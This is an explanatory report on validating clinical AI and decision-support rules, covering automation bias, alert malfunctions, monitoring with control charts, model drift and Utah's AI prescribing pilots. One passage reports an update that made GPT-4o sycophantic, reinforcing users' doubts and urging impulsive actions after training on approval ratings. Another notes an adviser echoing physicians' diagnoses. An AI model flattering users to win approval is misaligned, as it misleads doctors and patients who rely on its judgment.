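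The format of an AI's advice affects how accurate its users are. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomised 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4 (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. A step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but either of these smaller gains could have been due to chance.

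Spitzer and colleagues credit the step-by-step format with helping radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the format that listed five possible diagnoses. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time when it came with almost no reasoning. With the list, they followed a wrong top suggestion 63.3% to 80.0% of the time. The model was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%, against 75% for the plain diagnosis), which would have helped anyone who trusted it. The clearest lesson is to avoid the list, because five named diseases can look like a complete set and a doctor may stop thinking of others.

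Citations are meant to let doctors check a tool's answer, but they can also persuade doctors to accept a wrong one. In Chanda's study, physicians rated whether each cited source supported the tool's answer. When the physicians were initially right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 instances if they thought no source supported the tool, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

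In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some people saw the AI's separate conclusion from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed. Those who saw the separate conclusions followed the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. People treated agreement between the two as proof that the AI was right, and disagreement didn't change their decisions.

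*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced excessive reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. That condition helps explain why explanations succeed in some studies and fail in others. A marked route through a maze would meet it, since you can follow the route with a finger. The three-rule system's explanation wouldn't, because a physician would have to look up the drug to check the limit of 30.

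### Warnings attached to individual answers

A tool can also show how likely a particular answer is to be right. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in using AI. The design was similar to that of the earlier Pakistani trial, with six cases, optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 and planted errors in three recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of scores from three other language models.

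Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be slight or large. Because the trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case light together, it can't show which of them worked. The light seems the more likely cause, because a single figure for all cases gives no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another.

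In this arrangement, other models do much of the detecting, and the physician decides whether to act on their warning. It will fail when the models share a mistake, and a green light on a wrong answer might be worse than no light. False alarms do harm too. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on an AI whether or not the AI was correct.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

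If people record their own answer first, they can't simply adopt the tool's. Xu and colleagues found some support for this among physicians who received language-model explanations. Showing the advice first raised by 19 points the share who were right only when the AI was right. But participants could answer a second time with either order, and after that the order made no difference to average accuracy.

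*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomised 70 American physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either from the start or after writing down their own diagnosis. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. No errors had been planted in the AI's advice, and the AI alone scored 87%, so deferring to it was usually a good idea. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the advice is bad.

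Physicians in the trial's second group, who asked the AI for a second opinion, pasted in their own answers along with the case. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggest that it didn't always do so. The AI may therefore repeat a physician's diagnosis back to her, which would look like confirmation. It would be safer to give it only the facts of the case.

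Committing to an answer first is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which interrupt people before they can accept advice automatically. Another is requiring users to consider why the advice might be wrong. *AI Watchdog* concludes that these methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, but it also cites an experiment in which three of them failed. The 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and the methods were least effective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the methods that reduced excessive reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. In a busy clinic, staff may type anything to get past a required response.

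### Telling users where the tool fails

Lehner and colleagues favoured giving users an accurate picture of the tool's weaknesses. They cited a 1987 experiment in which even a rudimentary understanding of how an expert system worked could improve performance dramatically, and used a model to show why this might be so. If the tool is right only 55% of the time, but the user accepts 90% of its right advice and only 10% of its wrong advice, together they are right 68% of the time. A user who accepts a random half of a better tool's advice is right 55% of the time. Lehner and colleagues noted, however, that few developers helped users in this way.

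The tool could also apply such knowledge itself, by flagging cases with missing data or cases where a small change in the inputs would reverse its advice. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study of 227 radiologists, outlined a scheme at the transplant symposium that goes further by dividing up the work. The AI handles the cases it is confident about, and clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. Clinicians then don't have to second-guess every answer, but nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident, including any it gets wrong.

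Notices to users are most useful for known weaknesses that are hard to remove, such as the imatinib program's inability to recognise some faulty blood samples. It is better to correct a known fault like the wrong limit in Rule 3, and notices cannot cover faults that nobody has found.

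## Why does a tool that passed its tests go wrong later?

Some faults don't exist when a tool is tested. A rule can be correct at release and fail later because something around it changes, such as a drug's code number or the software that runs the rule. The best evidence comes from clinical decision support, because hospital software logs its alerts and researchers have reviewed the logs.

### A reminder that faded away

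Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, often makes the thyroid underactive. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a rule reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes how the rule failed.

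The hospital's record system identified drugs by number. In November 2009 amiodarone's number changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule that triggered reminders for patients on the drug, so it still checked for 40. Doctors continued to get reminders for patients who were already on amiodarone, because their records kept the old number, but not for patients who started it after the change.

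For the first year this made no difference, because the rule applied only to people who had taken amiodarone for at least a year. After that, the number of reminders fell gradually as some existing patients stopped taking the drug and new patients started it.

In February 2013, while demonstrating the system to other researchers, Wright happened to choose this reminder as an example. The reminder did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. Staff corrected the rule the next day, more than three years after the number had changed.

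### Three more malfunctions at the same hospital

The researchers then graphed how often each of the system's 201 active alerts had appeared over the years. One graph immediately looked wrong because it showed that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. The matching reminders for children of other ages had continued as normal.

Someone had added two conditions to the rule, one about the child's sex and one about smoking, without specifying their values. The software treated the incomplete conditions as false, so the rule could never apply. The person may have meant to edit a different rule, in which case any testing would have concentrated on that one. The hospital's log of rule changes had no entry for the edit or for its removal two years later, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what happened.

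The third malfunction followed a software upgrade that included some tidying of the code for processing reminders. The tidying should have had no effect on the reminders, but alerts appeared for all sorts of patients who didn't need them. For example, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed alerts for mammograms and cervical smears.

In the fourth case, the rule was sound and nobody had edited it. It recommended aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease who weren't already taking one, and it relied on a separate service to identify which drugs qualified. After a reboot, a database problem caused that service to identify none, so the alert appeared even for patients who were taking aspirin.

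| Alert | What changed | Estimated effect | How long it lasted | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | Drug's code number | 9,774 alerts too few | 39 months | A researcher, by chance |
| Lead test | Accidental edit | 176,708 too few | 850 days | Researchers, from old logs |
| All alerts | Software upgrade | 859,182 too many | A few days | Users, immediately |
| Aspirin | Outside service | 69,592 too many | 19 days | Users, almost immediately |

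The researchers made these estimates by comparing the number of alerts that appeared with the number they expected from the periods when each rule worked. The estimates count alerts, not patients, and the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

To see whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues sent a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, who oversee the use of clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields were the most common causes, each named by 18 officers.

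Twenty-nine volunteers are too few to establish how common malfunctions are in American hospitals. Officers who had recently dealt with one may have been more likely to answer, which would make 93% too high. But officers could report only the malfunctions that someone had found, which could make the figure too low. Before February 2013, for example, the Boston hospital would have left out its thyroid reminder because nobody had noticed the malfunction. The survey does show that the problem extends beyond one hospital with home-made software, since nearly all the organisations represented on the mailing list appear to use commercial products.

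### What changes after release

After the survey, Wright and colleagues published a collection of 68 malfunctions from 14 sites, classified by cause, how people discovered them, when they began, and how they affected the alerts. In 37 cases the rule had never worked correctly in live use, and in the other 31 it worked at first and failed later. The collection mostly leaves out faults that testers caught before release, so most of the 37 had also got past whatever testing there was.

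New or changed codes are a recurring cause. One laboratory moved to a new version of the thyroid test and changed its code from "TSH" to "TSH3". An alert that looked for "TSH" then began prompting doctors to order the test for patients who had just had it. The changed drug code in Boston had instead stopped a reminder from appearing, because that code identified patients who needed the reminder, whereas the test code identified patients who didn't.

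Sometimes the live rule differs from the one the testers approved. Hospitals usually build and test rules in separate copies of the record system before moving them to the live one, and seven of the 68 malfunctions arose during the move. Several organisations had to rebuild their rules by hand in each copy. Another ten malfunctions came from defects in the record software, and these defects nearly always appeared during upgrades.

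An edit to one rule can also break another if they share a component. At one site, several rules used the same list of codes for coronary artery disease, and someone corrected the list to fix one rule without knowing that another depended on it. A tool can also fail because someone misses a routine task. A flu vaccination reminder had to be switched on by hand every year, and in two separate years it never appeared because the person responsible was on leave.

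A rule can go wrong because a company launches a new product. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which software mishandled the way patients take a drug. Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking. One organisation had an alert for smokers who weren't taking a drug to help them quit, and its list of those drugs included varenicline in any form. In 2021 the American regulator approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the record system automatically added it to the list. The alert then stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray. One of the researchers discovered the problem after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

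Timolol eye drops caused a similar problem at several organisations. Timolol is a beta-blocker, a type of drug that many heart patients need, but the drops treat glaucoma. Alerts recommending a beta-blocker did not appear for heart patients who used the drops, because the rules counted these patients as already taking one. Taking account of how a drug is given can also cause errors. Another organisation's software ignored duplicate drugs if the patient took them by different routes, so it gave no warning when a doctor prescribed an injected blood thinner to someone already taking one by mouth.

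Medical advice changes as well. A hospital that had copied an older kidney limit for nitrofurantoin into its software would have needed to revise the rule after the British regulator's notice in 2014. The old rule would still have matched its specification and passed any tests based on the old advice.

Finally, the patients or the staff's working practices can change. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, mention an infection-control alert that staff began overriding much more often around the time their hospitals ended universal masking, although nobody had edited the alert. Statistical tools are exposed to such changes because they learn from past data. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which performance deteriorated over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and data sets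 from several fields. It cautions that this figure doesn't estimate how many pathology tools will deteriorate, and that deterioration is possible but not certain.

Some faults that turn up after release were there from the start. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* used the same classification for a single alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The researchers found eight malfunctions during the alert's development and use, and the most common cause was a mistake in the original design or construction.

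### Rule 3 stops working

Suppose the laboratory that supplies data to the three-rule system renames its "kidney clearance" field "creatinine clearance". Rule 3 still looks for a number under the old name and finds nothing. If the engine treats a condition as false when it has no value to check, as many programs do, Rule 3 stops applying.

Before the change, the system withheld drug A from a patient with an infection, no allergy and a clearance of 20. Now Rule 1 recommends the drug and nothing overrides the recommendation. Correcting the limit from 30 to 60 would make no difference, because the system never gets as far as comparing the clearance with the limit.

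The staff might even think that the system had improved. It used to recommend nothing for this patient, and now it gives an answer.

A program that checks the rules can report that no input can satisfy Rule 3 only if it has an up-to-date list of the laboratory's fields. Regression tests will pass if the stored cases still use the field's old name. To expose the fault, a tester would have to send a patient's result through the live connection from the laboratory.

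The wording of the rules affects whether anyone notices the failure. Suppose Rule 1 had recommended drug A only if the clearance was at least 30, instead of relying on Rule 3. After the laboratory renamed the field, the system would have stopped recommending drug A for anyone, and the staff would probably have noticed within a day. An engine that requests missing information, as MYCIN did, would also have revealed the problem by prompting physicians for a number that used to arrive automatically.

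The change would be easy to overlook because the laboratory has no reason to think it affects a system that gives medical advice. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, lists new analysers, different reference intervals and changes in reporting format among the local changes that can make an earlier evaluation less valid.

### Why missing alerts go unnoticed

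As with the swallowing alert in Dallas, users complain about unnecessary alerts but see nothing to report when a necessary one is missing, because the screen looks the same as it would for a patient who didn't need one. To notice the problem, a doctor would have to remember the test without the reminder and then wonder why no reminder appeared. Doctors who have relied on the reminder for years may be less likely to remember the test.

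One hospital in the collection of 68 cases used an outside service to check whether the scans doctors ordered were appropriate. The connection failed for four days, and an alert that had appeared more than 1,000 times a day stopped appearing. Nobody complained, and the hospital found out because an automatic monitor detected that the count had fallen to zero.

Users can also explain what is wrong with an alert. One system issued reminders to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine even in patients who were only using it as eye drops. Doctors overrode the reminders with comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and the hospital then corrected the rule.

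In the collection, 33 malfunctions caused unnecessary alerts and 18 suppressed necessary ones. Users reported more than half of all the cases, and they mostly notice unnecessary alerts, so the true share of malfunctions that suppress necessary alerts is probably higher.

A short pilot can also miss a fault because the rule may rarely apply. Trinkley, Kahn and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating the Practical Robust Implementation and Sustainability Model With Best Practices*, describe an alert that recommended beta-blockers for certain patients with heart failure. The team piloted it for two weeks. A month after deployment, a clinician pointed out an error in how they had built it. They think they would probably have found the error during the pilot if the alert had appeared more often.

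Suppose patients who would expose a particular fault arrive at a clinic at random, one every four weeks on average. The expected number in a two-week pilot is 0.5, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. With ten similar clinics over the same two weeks, the expected number would be 5 and the chance of seeing none would fall below 1%. This supports Trinkley and colleagues' suggestion that a wide release with careful monitoring can serve as the pilot for an alert that seldom appears, although any fault would then reach more patients before someone corrects it.

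Even a large pilot that lasted less than a year would have missed the problem with the thyroid reminder. A pilot also cannot reveal faults that later changes create.

### When the model behind the tool changes

An adviser built on a language model has another weakness if its owner rents the model, because the supplier can change the model without asking. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the model stays the same but the supplier delivers it differently, for example with new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the supplier removes the model or replaces it with another under the same name.

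In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model much too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it reinforced users' doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

The update did well in the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for excessive agreement, and the company went ahead. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the excessive agreement. The user trial also relied partly on such ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people.

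*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* warns that such a model might endorse whatever diagnosis the user suggested. It also says the problem never affected the API, through which other companies' software uses the model. A doctor who typed questions into ChatGPT that weekend was therefore exposed to the problem, but a hospital tool that used the API was not.

A product can also get worse when the underlying model hasn't changed. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

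- On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning the model did, to make it respond faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a feature that was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning repeatedly, so the model seemed forgetful. The company fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model worse at programming. It removed this on 20 April.

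The second change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Its bug appeared only after a long break, much as a fault in a rarely applied rule appears only when that rule is used. The third change showed no sign of harm in weeks of internal testing, but one of a broader set of evaluations that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop. Users' reports led the company to the problems, although it had trouble at first telling those reports from ordinary complaints.

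Updates can change a chatbot's medical answers for better or worse. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compares three chatbots' answers to the same 12 scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini's answer changed in seven scenarios, Copilot's in five and ChatGPT's in four. Some of the new answers were closer to medical guidelines and others were further from them. Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question on the same day, so the updates may not have caused all of these changes.

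Some of the evidence about APIs is uncertain in the same way. In a small set of programming tests, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that newer versions of Claude sometimes broke the required output format, which could stop other software from reading the answer. With one version, a database task passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change, but random variation could explain a single failure equally well.

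*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) has stronger evidence. Its researchers used GPT-4o as an evaluator in an experiment on how AI agents' preferences change. In May 2026 they found a clear effect, averaging 1.18 on their scale over eight runs. In June they repeated it with the same procedure and the same dated model version, and the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs. They concluded that OpenAI must have changed the model without saying so. That is plausible, but a fault in the researchers' own software could also have produced eight identical zeros, and they could not directly check what OpenAI was running.

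Outsiders generally can't check whether a company is running the model it tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer language models through an API. All nine let customers request a dated or numbered version instead of a general name such as "deepseek-chat", which has referred to several successive models since May 2024. But none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the company was running the model described in its safety evaluations.

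A hospital can avoid depending on such assurances by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, as *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests. The hospital would then decide when the model and its instructions changed, but it would still have to watch for changes in its laboratory codes, drug lists and patients.

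## What does ongoing validation involve, and is it worth the cost?

Ongoing validation continues for as long as a tool is in use. In *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts*, Wright, Ash and colleagues (2018) asked a panel of experts what ongoing validation of hospital alerts should include. The panel cut a list of 72 suggested practices to 47 and rated each for importance and feasibility. The researchers call the 47 an ideal because many organisations lack the money or staff for all of them.

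A shorter list would have seven parts. Each rule has an owner, and someone checks it on the live system after a change. The organisation counts how often the rule applies, has experts review a sample of decisions, and gives staff a way to report problems. It also reviews the knowledge behind the rule on a fixed date and has a procedure for switching the rule off.

### An owner and a live check

An owner is a named person who remains responsible for a rule after its release. At the Mayo Clinic, the people who requested a new alert had to report on its value within about three months. Al Wahsh and colleagues found that after this first follow-up, it was unclear who on the clinical side was responsible for improving the alert. They recommend giving each alert a permanent owner from the department that uses it.

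The owner of Rule 3 should be a kidney specialist or a pharmacist, because the analyst who typed the rule can't tell whether 30 is the right limit. But the owner won't know that the laboratory is about to rename a field unless someone tells them. A hospital in Portland, Oregon, has a system that warns analysts when a change in one part of its record software may affect another, but staff have to update the list of connections between parts by hand.

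After a change, someone should test the live system with an invented patient, such as one with a clearance of 20 for Rule 3. This is easy enough after an edit to the rule itself, but a rule can also break without being edited. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) studied the Portland hospital in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*. They concluded that its staff probably couldn't retest the alerts after every change to the record software, because changes were so frequent. The researchers looked for malfunctions by checking how often each alert appeared.

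### Watching the counts

A control chart is a graph of a count over time, with a line at the average and a limit on either side. If events occur independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the count, which measures its usual spread, is about the square root of the average. The limits are normally three standard deviations from the average c:

c − 3√c and c + 3√c.

An alert that appears 100 times a month on average therefore has limits of 70 and 130. A monthly count outside those limits is probably not due to chance.

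Kassakian and colleagues tested for four patterns: a single point outside the limits; two out of three consecutive points more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side; eight points in a row on one side of the average; and six in a row that steadily rose or fell. The last two tests can detect a slow decline like that of the thyroid reminder in Boston, where no single month may look odd. If each point is equally likely to be above or below the average, eight in a row will fall on the same side less than 1% of the time.

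The researchers had five years of records for 226 alerts. One of them looked at a graph of each alert and picked out 21 that seemed wrong. The team then searched the editing records and questioned staff about each one. Four were malfunctions, eight reflected real changes in the hospital's work, and the team could not explain the other nine. Some of the changes were up to five years old, and the software overwrote the old version of a rule whenever somebody edited it.

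One of the four faulty alerts was for flu vaccination, and staff had forgotten to switch it on in two different winters. Another reminded staff to record the height of cancer patients, which they need to calculate chemotherapy doses. It stopped appearing when the hospital closed the "department" it was attached to, which existed in the software mainly for billing and scheduling.

The third alert concerned enoxaparin, a blood thinner. It was attached to a dummy entry in the drug list that was supposed to send doctors to a special order form. During routine maintenance, someone added the real drug to the list. Doctors began choosing that instead, and the alert went from appearing 60–100 times a month to fewer than ten.

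The fourth alert recommended certain drugs for heart disease. Its frequency at least doubled on the day someone edited it. The edit added to the list of drugs that suppress the alert, so the alert should have appeared less often, and nobody could explain why it appeared more often.

Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions. At this rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would have slightly more than one malfunction a year. The true rate may well be higher, because some of the nine unexplained cases were probably malfunctions too, and the team didn't investigate alerts whose graphs looked normal.

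Control charts worked for only 154 of the 226 alerts, because the rest had no long period of steady counts to serve as a baseline. Those 154 included 19 of the alerts that had looked wrong to the researcher, and the charts flagged 18 of them. Kassakian and colleagues report this as a sensitivity of 95%, but the figure measures how well the charts agreed with one person's visual judgment, since nobody knew how many malfunctions there really were.

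The charts also flagged 44 alerts that had looked normal, about a third of the normal-looking alerts they covered. The researchers counted the 44 as false alarms without investigating them, so a few may have been malfunctions missed by eye.

A hospital that starts charting its alert counts now should get better results than the researchers, who had to calculate each average from the whole five years, including any months when the alert was broken. If staff first confirm that an alert works, they can use its count from that time as the baseline. They can also investigate a sudden change while people still remember what they did that week.

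### How long a silence has to last

Suppose an alert appears an average of 20 times a day. Its limits are about 7 and 33, so a day with no appearances is far below the lower limit. If appearances are independent, the chance of such a day while the alert is working is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. A program that checks the counts every midnight would catch the failure on the first day.

An alert that appears once a month on average is much harder to monitor. Even when it is working, the chance that it won't appear is 37% (e⁻¹) over one month, 14% over two and 5% over three. The hospital needs about three months without an alert before it can be 95% confident that something is wrong. (The calculation is the same as for the 3/n bound on a clean test.) By then, if the alert has failed, about three patients who needed it will have gone without it.

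A control chart's outer limits would never detect this failure, because the lower limit is three standard deviations below the average, which here is 1 − 3, or −2, and a count can't be negative. The lower limit is above zero only for alerts that appear more than nine times per period on average. For rare alerts, it is better to put an invented patient who should trigger the alert through the live system every week than to wait for a real one.

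Chance also produces false alarms. A count that follows a bell curve falls outside the three-standard-deviation limits about 0.3% of the time. For 200 alerts, that means six or seven false alarms a year with monthly charts and about 200 with daily charts, so it makes sense to reserve daily charts for alerts whose failure would be dangerous within a day. Real counts vary more than this because many clinics close at weekends, so it also makes sense to compare Mondays with Mondays.

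A total can hide a local failure. If ten similar clinics produce 20 alerts a day in total and the alert stops working at one of them, the total falls to 18. Nobody would notice the failure unless they kept separate counts for each clinic.

A hospital is also more likely to notice a failure if it counts how often each rule fires, not only how often each drug is recommended. Suppose the three-rule system sees 100 patients a day who have an infection and no allergy, and an average of two have a clearance below 30. If the laboratory renames its field and Rule 3 stops working, recommendations for drug A rise from about 98 a day to 100, which is easy to miss. But Rule 3 goes from firing about twice a day to never firing. If the rule still worked, the chance of it not firing for two days would be below 2%.

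No count would reveal that Rule 3's limit should have been 60, because the limit was wrong from the start and the error has never caused a change in the system's output.

### A sound rule in a changed hospital

The Mayo Clinic's review covered about 1,500 interruptive alerts, which are pop-ups that users must respond to before they can continue. Al Wahsh and colleagues looked at how often, between January and June 2023, hospital staff overrode these alerts by dismissing them without acting on them. Just 11 of the alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

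The worst alert was a prompt to verify the medicines that a newly admitted patient had been taking at home. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and users took no action 99% of the time. A panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff explained that pharmacists and doctors share this job, and the prompt appears if a doctor opens the record before the pharmacist has finished. Another alert asked nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It could appear because of an old diagnosis of depression, even if the patient had come to hospital for something else.

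Eight of the 11 alerts had steady override rates, but overrides of the other three rose sharply. One of these warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site, and the panel didn't know the alert well enough to explain why.

A technical group found no error in the alert's logic, which nobody had changed. Interviews with staff revealed that the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around the time of the jump. The designers had meant the alert for infection-control administrators, but someone had later extended it to bedside nurses, who felt that checking isolation precautions wasn't their job. Many of the nurses were also new. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert only to the administrators, without interrupting them.

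The rule would have passed any inspection, and any test written before the masking policy changed. The counts showed that something had happened, but finding out what required talking to nurses.

Override rates are a crude measure, however. Users may override an alert because it is wrong, it comes at a bad moment, or they have stopped reading alerts. In Khan and Schnipper (2026), *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a member of the information systems staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston said that even 20% acceptance made for "a really good" alert. By that standard, a high override rate would probably not make staff suspect that an alert was faulty.

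### Reviewing a sample: Utah's acne pilot

An expert has to check some of a tool's answers to find out whether they are right. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes topical acne treatments. The AI treats only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Patients answer questions about their medical history and scan their face with a phone.

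ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
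- After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a human.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Reviewing everything at first and less later is sensible, since the early cases are when the least is known about how the tool performs. But the last stage could be weak if few people use the app. Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a month and 1% of them are wrong. A physician reviews 20, and the chance that they include at least one error is

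1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

The physician would have to review 299 prescriptions for a 95% chance of seeing an error. At 20 a month, that would take 15 months, longer than the whole pilot. By then the AI would have issued almost 3,000 prescriptions, about 30 of them wrong.

At 2,000 prescriptions a month, the physician would review 200 at the same 10% rate and have an 87% chance of seeing an error in the first month. A fixed percentage therefore gives the least protection when there are few patients. A minimum number of reviews each month, such as 100, would be safer and would add little work for a treatment this simple.

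The safety targets also prove less than they seem to. If 500 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. Acne treatments usually take weeks to work, so the first stage could end before anyone knows whether the early prescriptions helped. The 95% target allows five disagreements in 100 cases, and a disagreement about the strength of a cream matters much less than one about whether the patient has acne.

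Agreement may also be too high if the physicians see the AI's prescription before forming their own opinion, which is how people normally review prescriptions. The company could check for this by having a physician prescribe for some cases using only the photographs and questionnaire, then comparing those prescriptions with the AI's.

As in testing before release, a random sample works best alongside some cases chosen on purpose, such as patients just above Rule 3's limit.

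In a Utah pilot, an AI renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is a good idea because a fault may affect only one. The state's data show that the reviewing clinicians mostly agreed with the AI, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*.

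Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that in such pilots, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The consumer group is right about how the pilots work, but whether this is a problem depends on the drug. Reviewing every prescription indefinitely would cost about as much as having doctors prescribe in the first place, which seems excessive for a mild acne cream. With a blood thinner, a mistake could kill the patient, and reviewing a 10% sample would leave nine patients in ten unprotected.

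### Reports from staff

Reviewers see only a sample, whereas nurses and pharmacists handle every prescription. For *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* (2024), Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues interviewed 25 people at three hospitals in Sydney about mistakes that come from using electronic records, such as choosing the wrong dose from a menu. The interviewees said that front-line staff found most of these mistakes. A pharmacist on the team that ran the record system said, "you don't have anything that can alert you".

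Staff probably miss far more than they find. Kinlay and colleagues cite earlier research at two hospitals that found 493 such errors, only 13% of which staff had detected before the study. A nurse who sees a dose on the screen has to work out whether the doctor meant to order it, and a wrong dose may look ordinary.

The hospital can make better use of the reports it gets. In Sydney, after a complaint, the record team searched the system for similar cases to see whether one person had made a mistake or the software was causing the same mistake everywhere. They also looked through monthly reports of pharmacists' interventions. At Brigham and Women's, by contrast, a doctor who helped design alerts told Khan and Schnipper that users could give feedback only through a comment box, and that most of the comments were very angry. Somebody has to read such comments, because they can still describe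 real faults.

### Review dates and withdrawal

Because medical advice changes, each rule needs a recorded source and a date for its next review. News such as the British notice about nitrofurantoin can require an earlier review.

Hospitals don't always keep to such plans. The information systems interviewee at Brigham and Women's admitted that "we've probably slacked a bit" in maintaining and reviewing alerts. When the hospital system changed its policy on the dyes used in medical scans, comparing the alerts with the new policy took months. One committee might meet only once a month, then refer the question to another.

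The same hospital rarely modified or withdrew alerts. Its staff were reluctant to add new ones because they already had too many, but they were also afraid of what might happen without them. If a patient came to harm after somebody had removed an alert, the hospital would have to explain the decision. Keeping useless alerts also does harm, because doctors learn to dismiss alerts unread, but nobody has to explain that harm.

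It would help to agree on the conditions for withdrawing a rule before it goes live. A hospital could decide, for example, to withdraw any alert that has no owner, is six months overdue for review, or has failed a live check for reasons nobody can explain.

Switching off a rule can be unsafe. If Rule 3 stops working and the hospital removes it, Rule 1 will go on recommending drug A to patients with failing kidneys. The hospital should suspend the whole recommendation until someone has repaired Rule 3, and tell the staff, who may be relying on the recommendation.

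### What the law requires

Utah imposed its monitoring duties by contract. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla Health to have an effective plan for monitoring risks and makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and maintenance. It provides for sharing data with state-vetted outside auditors after the company removes patients' identities. The company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm, which gives it a financial reason to look for mistakes.

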